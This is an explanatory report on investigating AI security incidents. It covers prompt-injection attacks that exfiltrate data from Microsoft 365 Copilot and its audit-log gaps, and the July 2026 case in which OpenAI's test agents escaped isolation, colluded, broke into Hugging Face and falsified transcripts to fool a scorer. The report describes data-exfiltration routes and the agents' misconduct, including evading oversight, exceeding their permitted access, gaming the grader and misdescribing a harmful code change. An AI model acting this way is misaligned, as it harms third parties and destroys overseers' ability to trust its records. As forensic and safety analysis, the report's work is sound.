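Microsoft told Goldman that Aim's report had let it fix the problem "before our customers were impacted". The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* made the more cautious claim that there was no evidence anyone had used the flaw maliciously. The headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* went furthest, stating that there was no data breach. The Hacker News' claim can be true even if nobody looked very hard for an attack, but supporting the other two requires a search that would have found one.

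Microsoft has not described such a search. Investigators could search stored emails for text addressed to an assistant, but attackers can word an instruction in many ways and recipients delete emails. Flags from Copilot's own classifier would be little help, since the attack got past it. Copilot's stored replies would be more useful, because an image address containing company data has few innocent explanations. Records of the outgoing requests might be better still. The browser rule allowed requests only to approved domains, so the data had to leave through one of those, and Microsoft presumably runs some of them.

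Microsoft could have tested any search on the accounts in which Aim's researchers had carried out the attack.

The search would also need to cover the whole period when the flaw could be exploited, and Microsoft has not said when that began. With the default retention of 180 days, a customer's log on 11 June 2025 went back only to mid-December 2024. Copilot was in use at least a year before that, judging by the sample log entries in Microsoft's documentation. Unless Microsoft kept longer records of its own, it could not have ruled out an attack in autumn 2024, for example.

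### What the audit log contains

Copilot writes an audit entry whenever a user interacts with it. Microsoft's current documentation lists the fields, and these are the most useful for investigating a leak:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `AccessedResources` | Files, emails and other items Copilot used, with any sensitivity label and whether the access succeeded |
| `XPIADetected` | Whether Copilot detected an injected instruction in one of those items |
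| `Contexts` | The document, chat or meeting the user had open |
| `Messages` | Identifiers of the prompt and the reply, and whether Copilot detected an attempt to break its rules |
| `AISystemPlugin` | Extensions in use, including `BingWebSearch` if Copilot searched the web |
| `AppHost` | The program the user was in, such as Word or Teams |

The entry leaves out the text of the conversation, as do those for Copilot Studio agents. According to an undated Microsoft training page, the entry also does not identify the user's device, though the sample entries include an IP address.

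Investigators can easily misread an empty list of accessed files. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a December 2023 entry for someone who used Copilot in Word with `AboutElephants.docx` open. The document appears under `Contexts`, but `AccessedResources` is empty. Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* (2024) announced that entries for meetings would start to include a link to the recording in the second half of March 2024. If the entry for a January 2024 meeting lists no recording, an investigator therefore cannot tell from it whether Copilot used one.

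The text of the conversation is stored in the user's mailbox, in a hidden folder that the user cannot normally open. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) explains how to retrieve it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal and compliance searches. A keyword search returns only the messages that contain the keyword, so it may return a reply without the question. An optional setting adds everything from the same interaction within 12 hours before and after each match.

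How long this text lasts depends on the customer's retention policy, and what the user sees in Copilot doesn't reliably show what survives. Under a delete-only policy, when a user deletes a chat, Microsoft moves the messages to a second hidden folder for at least a day, then erases them the next time a clean-up job runs, typically within a week. A policy that retains messages keeps them until its period ends, even if the user deletes them. A legal hold on the mailbox also stops the erasure, so an investigator should request one before interviewing anybody.

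Neither holds nor retention policies protect the "memories" that Copilot can save, which are facts about the user that it draws on in later conversations. Documents that users create with Copilot Pages are stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and need a separate hold from the one on the mailbox.

The stored prompt contains only what the employee typed, not the emails and file passages that Copilot retrieved to answer it. In an EchoLeak attack, the harmful instruction would be in one of those emails, and an investigator would have to find it through the list of accessed items. For some conversations before August 2025, that list was incomplete.

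### File reads missing from the log

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was developing a product that used Microsoft's audit log. On 4 July 2025 he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had read one. He then found he could cause this deliberately, as he explained in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. The log listed the file when he asked for a summary in the normal way, but omitted it when he also asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. This worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot.

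The audit log probably still contained an entry, but without the name of the file Copilot had read. Korman writes that the log was then "empty", which could mean that Copilot had written no entry, but heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, and Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* refers to file data missing from the records. If so, an investigator could still see that the employee had used Copilot at that moment.

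Korman's screenshots and Microsoft's response both support his account. He reported the fault the day he found it. Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing" on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although the status had not changed. When he asked why, Microsoft changed the status without explanation. On 2 August it told him that the full fix would come on 17 August and that he could publish the next day.

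Korman asked when the fault would get a CVE number. Microsoft replied that it assigned these numbers when customers had to act to protect themselves, and that they would get this repair automatically. Korman pointed out that this was not Microsoft's published policy. The EchoLeak case supports him, because Microsoft had given that flaw a number two months earlier even though customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft then gave a different reason, saying it had rated the fault "important" and not "critical". It had not told him about a rating before.

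Korman accepts that the second reason fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong, because it ties the decision to the rating and ignores whether customers need to assess their own risk. Heise online is harsher. It points out that Microsoft promised in 2024, after attackers stole a master key to its cloud, to number critical flaws in cloud services even when customers need not act. Strictly, that promise does not cover a flaw rated "important". But customers might still need to go back over old investigations, even if they do not have to install the fix.

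On 14 August Microsoft told Korman in a call that it had no plans to inform customers. He objected that the fault could occur by accident, that companies rely on the log to comply with US health-privacy law, and that courts use such logs as evidence. Korman wrote the pages that describe Microsoft's side of these exchanges, and Microsoft has not published its reasons for not informing customers.

Korman learned after his report that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had already found the fault and presented it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Heise online described it as likely that attackers and industrial spies have exploited the fault since then, but cited no case. No one has published how often users triggered it by accident. Korman's claim that any company using Copilot "probably" had a wrong log is plausible for a company with thousands of Copilot conversations,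 but less so for one with a few dozen.

### Inquiries into earlier dates

Because of the fault, an investigator can't conclude that Copilot used no files just because an entry names none, though an entry that does name a file is still good evidence that Copilot used it.

| Date of the conversation | What an entry with no file may mean |
|---|---|
| Before August 2024 | Nobody has published when the fault began, so Copilot may have read a file |
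| August 2024 to 9 July 2025 | Copilot may have read a file, by accident or because the user asked for no link |
| 10 July to 17 August 2025 | Microsoft was changing how Copilot behaved, so the same doubt applies |
| From 18 August 2025 | Copilot probably searched for no file, but may have used one the user had open |

Suppose a sales manager left for a competitor in May 2025 and the company wanted to know whether she had copied its price list. The log has 30 Copilot entries for her last week. None of them names the price list, but six name no file at all, and she could have used Copilot to read the list in any of those six interactions. In June 2025, a careful investigator would still have concluded that she had not used Copilot to read it.

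SharePoint's ordinary record of who opened which file would not fill the gap. Korman notes that Microsoft records a file read by Copilot as a Copilot interaction, not as access by the user. The investigator would have to retrieve the six conversations from her mailbox. A reply listing the company's prices would answer the question, and a request to leave out the link might too. If she had deleted the chats and no policy or hold had preserved them, the question would remain unanswered.

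Under default retention settings, the last log entries the fault could have affected expired around 13 February 2026. Companies that kept their logs longer can still re-examine them. Microsoft has not announced any attempt to fill in the missing files. It did not notify customers, so an investigator who closed such a case in June 2025 would have learned of the fault only through Korman or the press.

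Microsoft's documentation gave no warning either. In a copy from July 2025, before it fixed the fault, Microsoft stated that entries included references to the files Copilot had accessed.

### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

Korman's fault concerned what Copilot read. Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found a similar gap in the record of who had changed an agent's settings. Microsoft documents that the audit log captures administrative changes to Copilot Studio agents by default. In August 2025 the researchers created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the log to catch up. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) lists four kinds of change that left no entry:

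- changing how users must log in to the agent
- changing the settings for App Insights, a service that can keep the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other people
- publishing a new version

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the login, turned off the conversation record, published the agent, and then questioned it from outside the company as an anonymous visitor. The four missing log entries would have been the main evidence of these changes. The visitor's questions would not have been logged either, because Microsoft logs conversations with an agent only when the user has logged in. Datadog did not report that anybody had done this.

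Microsoft rated the gap "important" and fixed it by 5 October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four changes now produced entries. In November, the researchers found that the login and App Insights changes no longer produced them reliably. Microsoft announced another fix for 15 January 2026. On 2 March it said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. When Datadog published on 10 March, entries for those two changes still appeared only sometimes or not at all.

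Datadog's post is not quite consistent about this, because it also advises security teams to search for the same two entries and describes them as "now logging correctly". A search is still worthwhile, since finding an entry is evidence of a change, but finding nothing does not prove that the settings stayed the same. A company could test its own system by changing a trial agent's login and checking the log the next day, though that would show only how logging works now.

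For the weeks when the entries were missing, Datadog suggests looking at sign-ins to Copilot Studio and calls to its underlying platform. These records can narrow the suspects to people who were working in Copilot Studio at the time, but they do not show what each person changed.

### The confidential email fault

Companies can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to keep labelled material away from certain tools. In January 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising real customers' emails despite these protections. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* reports that customers discovered it on 21 January.

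The fault affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes Microsoft's alert that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing emails labeled confidential. Windows Central reports that Microsoft blamed an unspecified code error and began to roll out a fix in early February. This is stronger evidence than any of the researchers' demonstrations, because Microsoft acknowledged that the fault was affecting users' emails.

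It is much less clear that anyone saw an email they should not have seen. The folders belonged to the person asking, so Copilot was ordinarily summarising emails that person could already read. In a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said its access controls had "remained intact" but that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails. The controls that determine who can open an email may have worked while the rule meant to keep Copilot away from it failed. Microsoft's statements support only the claim that Copilot processed emails it should have left alone. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) goes further, stating that the fault "led to privacy breaches".

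According to Particle.news' *Microsoft Confirms Copilot Bug That Let AI Summarize Confidential Emails*, Microsoft did not say how many organisations were affected. A customer may have been able to count its own affected emails. The audit log should list each email Copilot used, with its label, so an administrator could search the entries from the weeks before the repair for labelled emails and check which were in Sent Items or Drafts. The search should start before 21 January, because customers noticed the fault that day and it may have begun earlier. By default, the entries from that day expired around 20 July 2026.

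An administrator who found such entries would then need to find out what the employees did with the summaries. If an employee pasted one into a message to a supplier, they would have shared confidential text without its label, and the evidence would be in the outgoing mail.

### Later disclosures in 2026

In 2026, researchers found more ways to get data out of Copilot. None of the three best-known disclosures included a confirmed victim, but each affects where an investigator would look.

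The SearchLeak attack, which the security company Varonis described in June, needed one click on a link that opened Copilot's search with the attacker's instructions already in it. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists login codes, emails and meeting details among the data at risk. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the data was sent in an image address through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and appeared in the logs of the attacker's server. The link is useful evidence because it may survive in an email or in the browser's history. Security.NL's *Microsoft 365 Copilot-lek maakte via één click diefstal e-mails mogelijk* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on 4 June and that Varonis advised companies to look for Copilot search links containing suspicious instructions.

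CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery, also used malicious links. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, published in August, it could plant false material that would persist in Copilot's memories. A legal hold does not protect memories, so an investigator would need to export them at once. A user who deleted an odd memory could destroy the best evidence of the attack.

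Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three more zero-click attacks on 3 December for Cato Networks. As with EchoLeak, a hostile email waited in the inbox until the user asked Copilot something. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* describes three ways out for the data:

| Route | How the data left | Where the request came from |
|---|---|---|
| Image | In an image address, passed on by Bing | The user's browser, then Bing |
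| Saved file | In a link inside a file that Copilot saved to OneDrive or SharePoint | Microsoft's background processing |
| Code | Sent by a program that Copilot ran | Microsoft's environment for running code |

In Cato's tests of the second route, the data reached the attacker between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, without anyone opening the file. The third route worked even though Microsoft said in its documentation that the environment blocked outgoing traffic. An investigator who relied on that documentation would have ruled out the route.

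Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports Cato's statement that it knew of no real attacks. Cato could not search Microsoft's records, so it could know only about its own customers and whatever others had reported.

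### Following one suspected leak

In this invented case, an engineering firm loses a contract in September 2026 to a rival that bid slightly less. In December the firm's security team reads about ReLeak and wonders whether the price leaked through Copilot. The team searches the audit log for every Copilot entry that lists the bid file, `bridge-bid.xlsx`, and finds one from 25 August under the name of Tom Berg, an estimator. Microsoft had not repaired any of the three routes by that date.

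| Step | What the team finds | How the trail could end here |
|---|---|---|
| Audit entry | At 09:31:20 Copilot read the bid file and an email from outside the firm; `XPIADetected` is false | The entry has expired, or omits the file |
| Prompt and reply | Berg asked for a summary of the bid; the reply includes an image address containing the price | Berg or a retention policy deleted the chat |
| Retrieved items | The email tells an assistant to put prices in an image address; the file's version history shows the same price that day | Berg deleted the email |
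| Outbound request | The firm's web log shows a connection from Berg's computer to Bing at 09:31:24 | The firm keeps no web log, or Berg was working from home |
| Arrival | Nothing | Only Microsoft and the attacker could have a record |

The audit entry alone would be weak evidence of a leak, because Copilot often retrieves an email and a file together to answer an ordinary question. The false value for `XPIADetected` does not rule out an attack in the email, because the classifier can miss one, as it did with EchoLeak. Even a true value would not have proved a leak, since Copilot might have detected the instruction and ignored it.

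Copilot's reply is the decisive record in this case because it contains an image whose address includes the price. Berg had no reason to ask for such an image, and the hostile email explains why Copilot produced one. Microsoft's documentation lists text, links and references as parts of the stored copy of a reply but does not mention images, so a real investigator might find the summary without the address. The team would then have evidence that Copilot read the email, but not that it followed the email's instructions.

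The connection to Bing fits the image route but is weak evidence by itself. People use Bing all day, and because the traffic is encrypted, a typical web log would show only the name of the site, not the full address. If the firm's equipment decrypts traffic and kept the address, the team could compare it with the one in the reply. A match would prove that the price left Berg's computer.

It would still not prove that the price reached the rival. Bing's logs could show whether it forwarded the request, and to which server, so the team should ask Microsoft for them promptly. The address in the reply might also identify that server, but attackers can rent one anonymously. The team would also have to consider that the rival may have made a similar estimate, or that somebody at the firm may have told it the price.

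If the data had left in a saved file, Berg's computer would have made no suspicious connection. The team would need to look for a file that appeared in his OneDrive around 09:31 and he did not remember creating. The link inside it would show what Copilot had tried to send, but the record of the request would be in Microsoft's systems.

The team found the entry only because it named the bid file. If Berg had asked his question in May 2025 and the hidden email had told Copilot not to link to its sources, the same search might have returned nothing. Korman tested requests typed by a user, so it is unknown whether an emailed instruction would have affected the log in the same way. To be safe, an investigator examining that period should retrieve all of an employee's Copilot conversations and read the replies for confidential figures, regardless of which files the log lists.

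## Rebuilding one incident from both sides: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the Copilot cases, nobody outside Microsoft could check whether data had reached an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This time, both companies examined their own records, and OpenAI let an outside team read many of the agents' transcripts.

OpenAI had been testing how well two models could attack software, a research model used only internally and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but from 8 July they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into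 Hugging Face's live systems using flaws in its software and credentials they had found exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they took more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

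For a week after the attack ended, neither company could have written that summary. Hugging Face had traces of the attack but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not yet know that they documented an attack on another company.

### What Hugging Face could recover

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company blamed a system of autonomous AI agents but did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

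Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this, but the providers' safety filters blocked the large amounts of real attack material it submitted because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company. It wrote that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but gave no error rate and did not explain how staff had checked the results.

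Some of what Hugging Face called "decoy activity" may have been wasted effort. The company said the analysis had separated this activity from real damage, but a log of commands is poor evidence that the attacker wanted to mislead anybody. METR later read the agents' reasoning and found few signs that they were trying to deceive people, though they did sometimes duplicate one another's work.

In late July, Hugging Face published a much longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (listed in Willison, 2026). Schneier (2026) quotes its description of the evidence in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It took the actions from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox (an isolated environment for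 running programs) and matched them to its own platform's logs. The sandbox was probably the one that OpenAI and METR describe, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up and the agents had taken over.

Matching the two logs can show whether the attacker or a staff member used an account to open a file, as in the example of Maria Ortiz and her agent. The sandbox log alone would show only that the attacker had requested the file.

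The total is a minimum, because the agents also had routes to the internet that bypassed the sandbox. The pattern over time is better supported, because two separate sets of records agree. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily figures, and 7,677 of the recovered actions, or 44%, fall on 11 July. METR found that the agents' messages to one another, which were stored at OpenAI, peaked on the same day.

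### What changed in Hugging Face's account

| Point | Account on 16 July | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | More than 17,000 | About 17,600 |
| Duration | Spread through its systems "over a weekend" | About four and a half days in all, two and a half of them inside its systems |
| Attacker | Agents running an unknown model | OpenAI's agents |
| Purpose | None given | To steal the solutions to a test |

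Most of these changes are additions, but Hugging Face corrected its own wording on the duration, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The correction affects which logs an investigator should save. Records from 11 July onwards would cover the break-in but not the two days of preparation.

The two companies still disagree about when the agents first controlled the outside sandbox. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's first recovered command with full control dates from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI puts the first confirmed access with full control at 11:34 UTC. A time-zone mistake would not explain the whole gap, because California is seven hours behind UTC in July and the two times are about seven and a half hours apart. OpenAI's "first" may instead mean the first case it could confirm, since its own timeline shows an agent sharing instructions for getting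 into the sandbox at 03:32, five hours before OpenAI's first confirmed entry. In that case, Hugging Face's earlier time is probably closer to the truth.

Accounts of the agents' purpose also differ. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal solutions, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many were already convinced that their task had no legitimate solution, and they hoped that records of other test runs would help them trick the scorer. METR's account has better support because it draws on reasoning that the agents wrote at the time, which Hugging Face did not have.

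### How the two inquiries met

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the attacker |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about unusual activity in its research systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
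| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

By 19 July, agents had moved on to attacking OpenAI's own systems. That day's alert concerned those attacks, and OpenAI says it saw no connection to Hugging Face at first. While investigating, its staff found that agents had been keeping files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced.

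Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights this detail from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found two other items: the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

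The credentials and the account would have been weaker evidence without the server name. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and the password for the Organization 1 account in a public archive, so an unrelated attacker could have found them too. An unrelated attacker's traces would be much less likely to include the name of an internal OpenAI server, and finding all three together makes a coincidence very unlikely.

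Hugging Face has not said when it first noticed the server name. It may have had the name by 16 July without recognising whose server it was. A victim that finds a server name it can't identify could send it to the companies most likely to own the server, because only the owner can search the matching transcripts.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first disclosure as the victim's view, to which OpenAI then added the attacker's identity. At first OpenAI added little else. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) compared the two accounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's ran to 23 printed pages at the time. OpenAI presented its own timeline at Black Hat a week later and published its full report on 26 August.

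### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report lists several earlier signs of trouble:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
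- On 4 July, the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found the next day that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system, blocked the route the agents had used, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

The agents found a new way to communicate the day after the restart. OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response. But OpenAI's responders had already identified a message board on 27 June, so the information either did not reach those leaders or did not seem important to them. The alert tickets and the messages between the on-call staff and their managers would show which, but OpenAI has not published them.

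OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring, which reads the agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its engineers built this monitoring after the incident, when they knew what to look for. The claim would be more convincing if OpenAI reported how often the monitor raises false alarms, because in June the staff received an alert and decided it didn't justify stopping the run.

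### Six days at OpenAI

METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On 29 July it agreed with OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company over three visits. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought. Using both, they could trace which agents had shared a discovery, which had read it and what the readers did next.

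On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, and later about 200 more. On the second visit, the investigators tested how much of the activity these transcripts covered. They took 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about Hugging Face and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

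METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, but said it was willing to publish without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI initially chose that faster option. After the coverage test, OpenAI invited METR back and searched for every ExploitGym transcript from those days that contained the message board's address. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR didn't discover until this third visit that agents had falsified some of the records, so a report published after the second visit would have left this out.

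### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated the test on the larger set with a new random sample of 100 messages. They left out the files, each of which the agents had split into hundreds of pieces. AI analysts searched the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each message.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
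| Found the agent, but a system reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the agent, but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found the script that probably wrote the message, but not when it did so | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, so METR probably counted one message twice. This makes little difference to the result.

Only one of the 100 sampled messages had no identified author, so METR concluded that its transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. It estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because 93 of the messages matched completely. The 95% confidence interval for that sample runs from about 86% to 97%. METR separately estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which would leave 96% to 97%, within that range.

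These percentages apply only to the main message board. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for that board, and METR drew its sample from the board too. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without using the board, METR could not have learned from this test that the agent's transcript was missing. METR found agents communicating elsewhere, but judged from the transcripts that this was a small share. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the improper communication that passed through Artifactory. METR thought this plausible but did not check it carefully.

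The board could also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained the access needed to edit or delete messages. METR saw agents try and fail to do so earlier, and thinks major changes are unlikely.

### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each agent but no times for individual actions. To work out the order in which hundreds of agents had acted, METR looked for places where an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking the computer's clock, and estimated the times in between.

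In an invented example, an agent checks the clock at entry 200 of its transcript and sees 10:00, then checks again at entry 260 and sees 10:30. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so METR's method would date it to 10:10. The method assumes that every entry took equally long. If entry 210 was a program that ran for 25 minutes, the agent would have reached entry 220 at about 10:27.

METR tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, so these tests mostly covered the parts of the transcripts that were easiest to date.

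OpenAI therefore retrieved exact times for 20 actions that METR had chosen. Ten were at points where the agent had learned the time, and METR's figures for these were correct to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such points, and METR's estimates for them were correct to within a few minutes. The check is useful because the exact times came from a different record, but ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors. Even if one estimate in ten were badly wrong, a sample of ten would include no bad estimates about a third of the time.

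The method seems to have been accurate enough for the main events. METR dates the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI's timeline has 09:41. METR puts the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. But the two timelines are not fully independent, because each organisation drew on some of the other's work.

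Exact times can mislead too if nobody knows what the action was for. OpenAI lists the agents' first message after the rebuild at 16:01 on 8 July. METR places the first real message on the main board at about 23:00 and says that the agent that posted it had been making test entries for about seven hours, so the 16:01 entry was probably a test. A server log would record both the same way, and METR could tell them apart only by reading the agent's reasoning.

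### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short units of text), so three people could not read them. METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI's safety filters hindered the work, as commercial filters had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI provided a version without them.

METR reports several errors by these analysts. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified records altogether.

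Some of the AI analysts' mistakes were errors of judgement. An agent in the attack had submitted a harmful change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had been too hard on the agent, since other agents had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable.

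METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the investigators used to examine the agents' conduct, had deliberately deceived them. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model, so it was examining other copies of itself. The investigators noticed no case of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have caught one. If OpenAI had been willing to let another developer's model see the transcripts, that model could have reread a sample as a check.

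Some of the analysts' findings are more reliable than others. When an analyst matched a message to the action that wrote it, a person could check the match by looking at both. The figure of about 700 attackers is harder to check, because it depends on what GPT-5.6 Sol counted, in each transcript, as taking part. METR's estimate of the share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts fell from around 50% to at least 20% under a narrower definition.

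METR and OpenAI also disagree about the number of stolen credentials. METR says that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says it found 14. An analyst's mistake could explain the difference, or METR may have counted something else. Hugging Face could probably settle the question from its record of which credentials the agents used.

### Falsified transcripts

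METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. In every case it found, the false entries were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning suggested that the entries were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. The true share is probably higher, because METR's search missed at least one known falsified transcript and better falsifications would be harder to find.

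A transcript is useful evidence because the agent normally cannot control what the harness records. That was not true here for some tool calls and results. An investigator therefore cannot take a transcript entry as proof that a command ran or produced the recorded output. A hash-chained log would not have helped, because these entries were already false when the harness wrote them.

The transcripts remain good evidence of what the agents were trying to do. METR searched for agents manipulating their own chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none, and the agents often wrote openly about their plans to cheat. Hugging Face's platform logs are better evidence of what the agents did to the company. But the agents had gained extensive access to some of its systems, so Hugging Face would need to confirm that they could not have tampered with the logs.

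The best test would be to compare each of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered with OpenAI's transcripts. An action that appeared in Hugging Face's logs but in no transcript could point to a falsified or missing record. OpenAI does not describe such a comparison in its report, and both of METR's main sources came from OpenAI.

OpenAI and METR also describe the falsification differently. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, and guessed that a grader checking for cheating would have read the same transcripts. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log, but neither organisation explains whether they do.

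### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI let METR examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR saw only one transcript from before 7 July. The two organisations also agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its planned repairs or how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR had included that last topic in its earlier proposals for such investigations. OpenAI is therefore the only source on the warnings it missed, including the alert of 27 June, which falls within the permitted dates.

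METR could request data but not search OpenAI's systems itself. It could not rerun the main model either, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to the model.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some details of the tests and of how it had trained the main model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers can't check this themselves, but METR saw the material.

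The objection to calling this investigation independent is that the company under investigation chose the dates, supplied the evidence and had the power to cut the report. It also supplied the AI analysts and let METR use roughly $400,000 worth of computing services for free. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it admits that some of its drafting and editing decisions were influenced by the risk that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

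METR replies that it took no payment for the work and stands by its substantive conclusions despite these pressures. It says that OpenAI answered questions openly, enabled corrections to the data and twice invited the team back. It also argues that bringing in outside researchers early sets a valuable precedent, even with limits on what they may examine.

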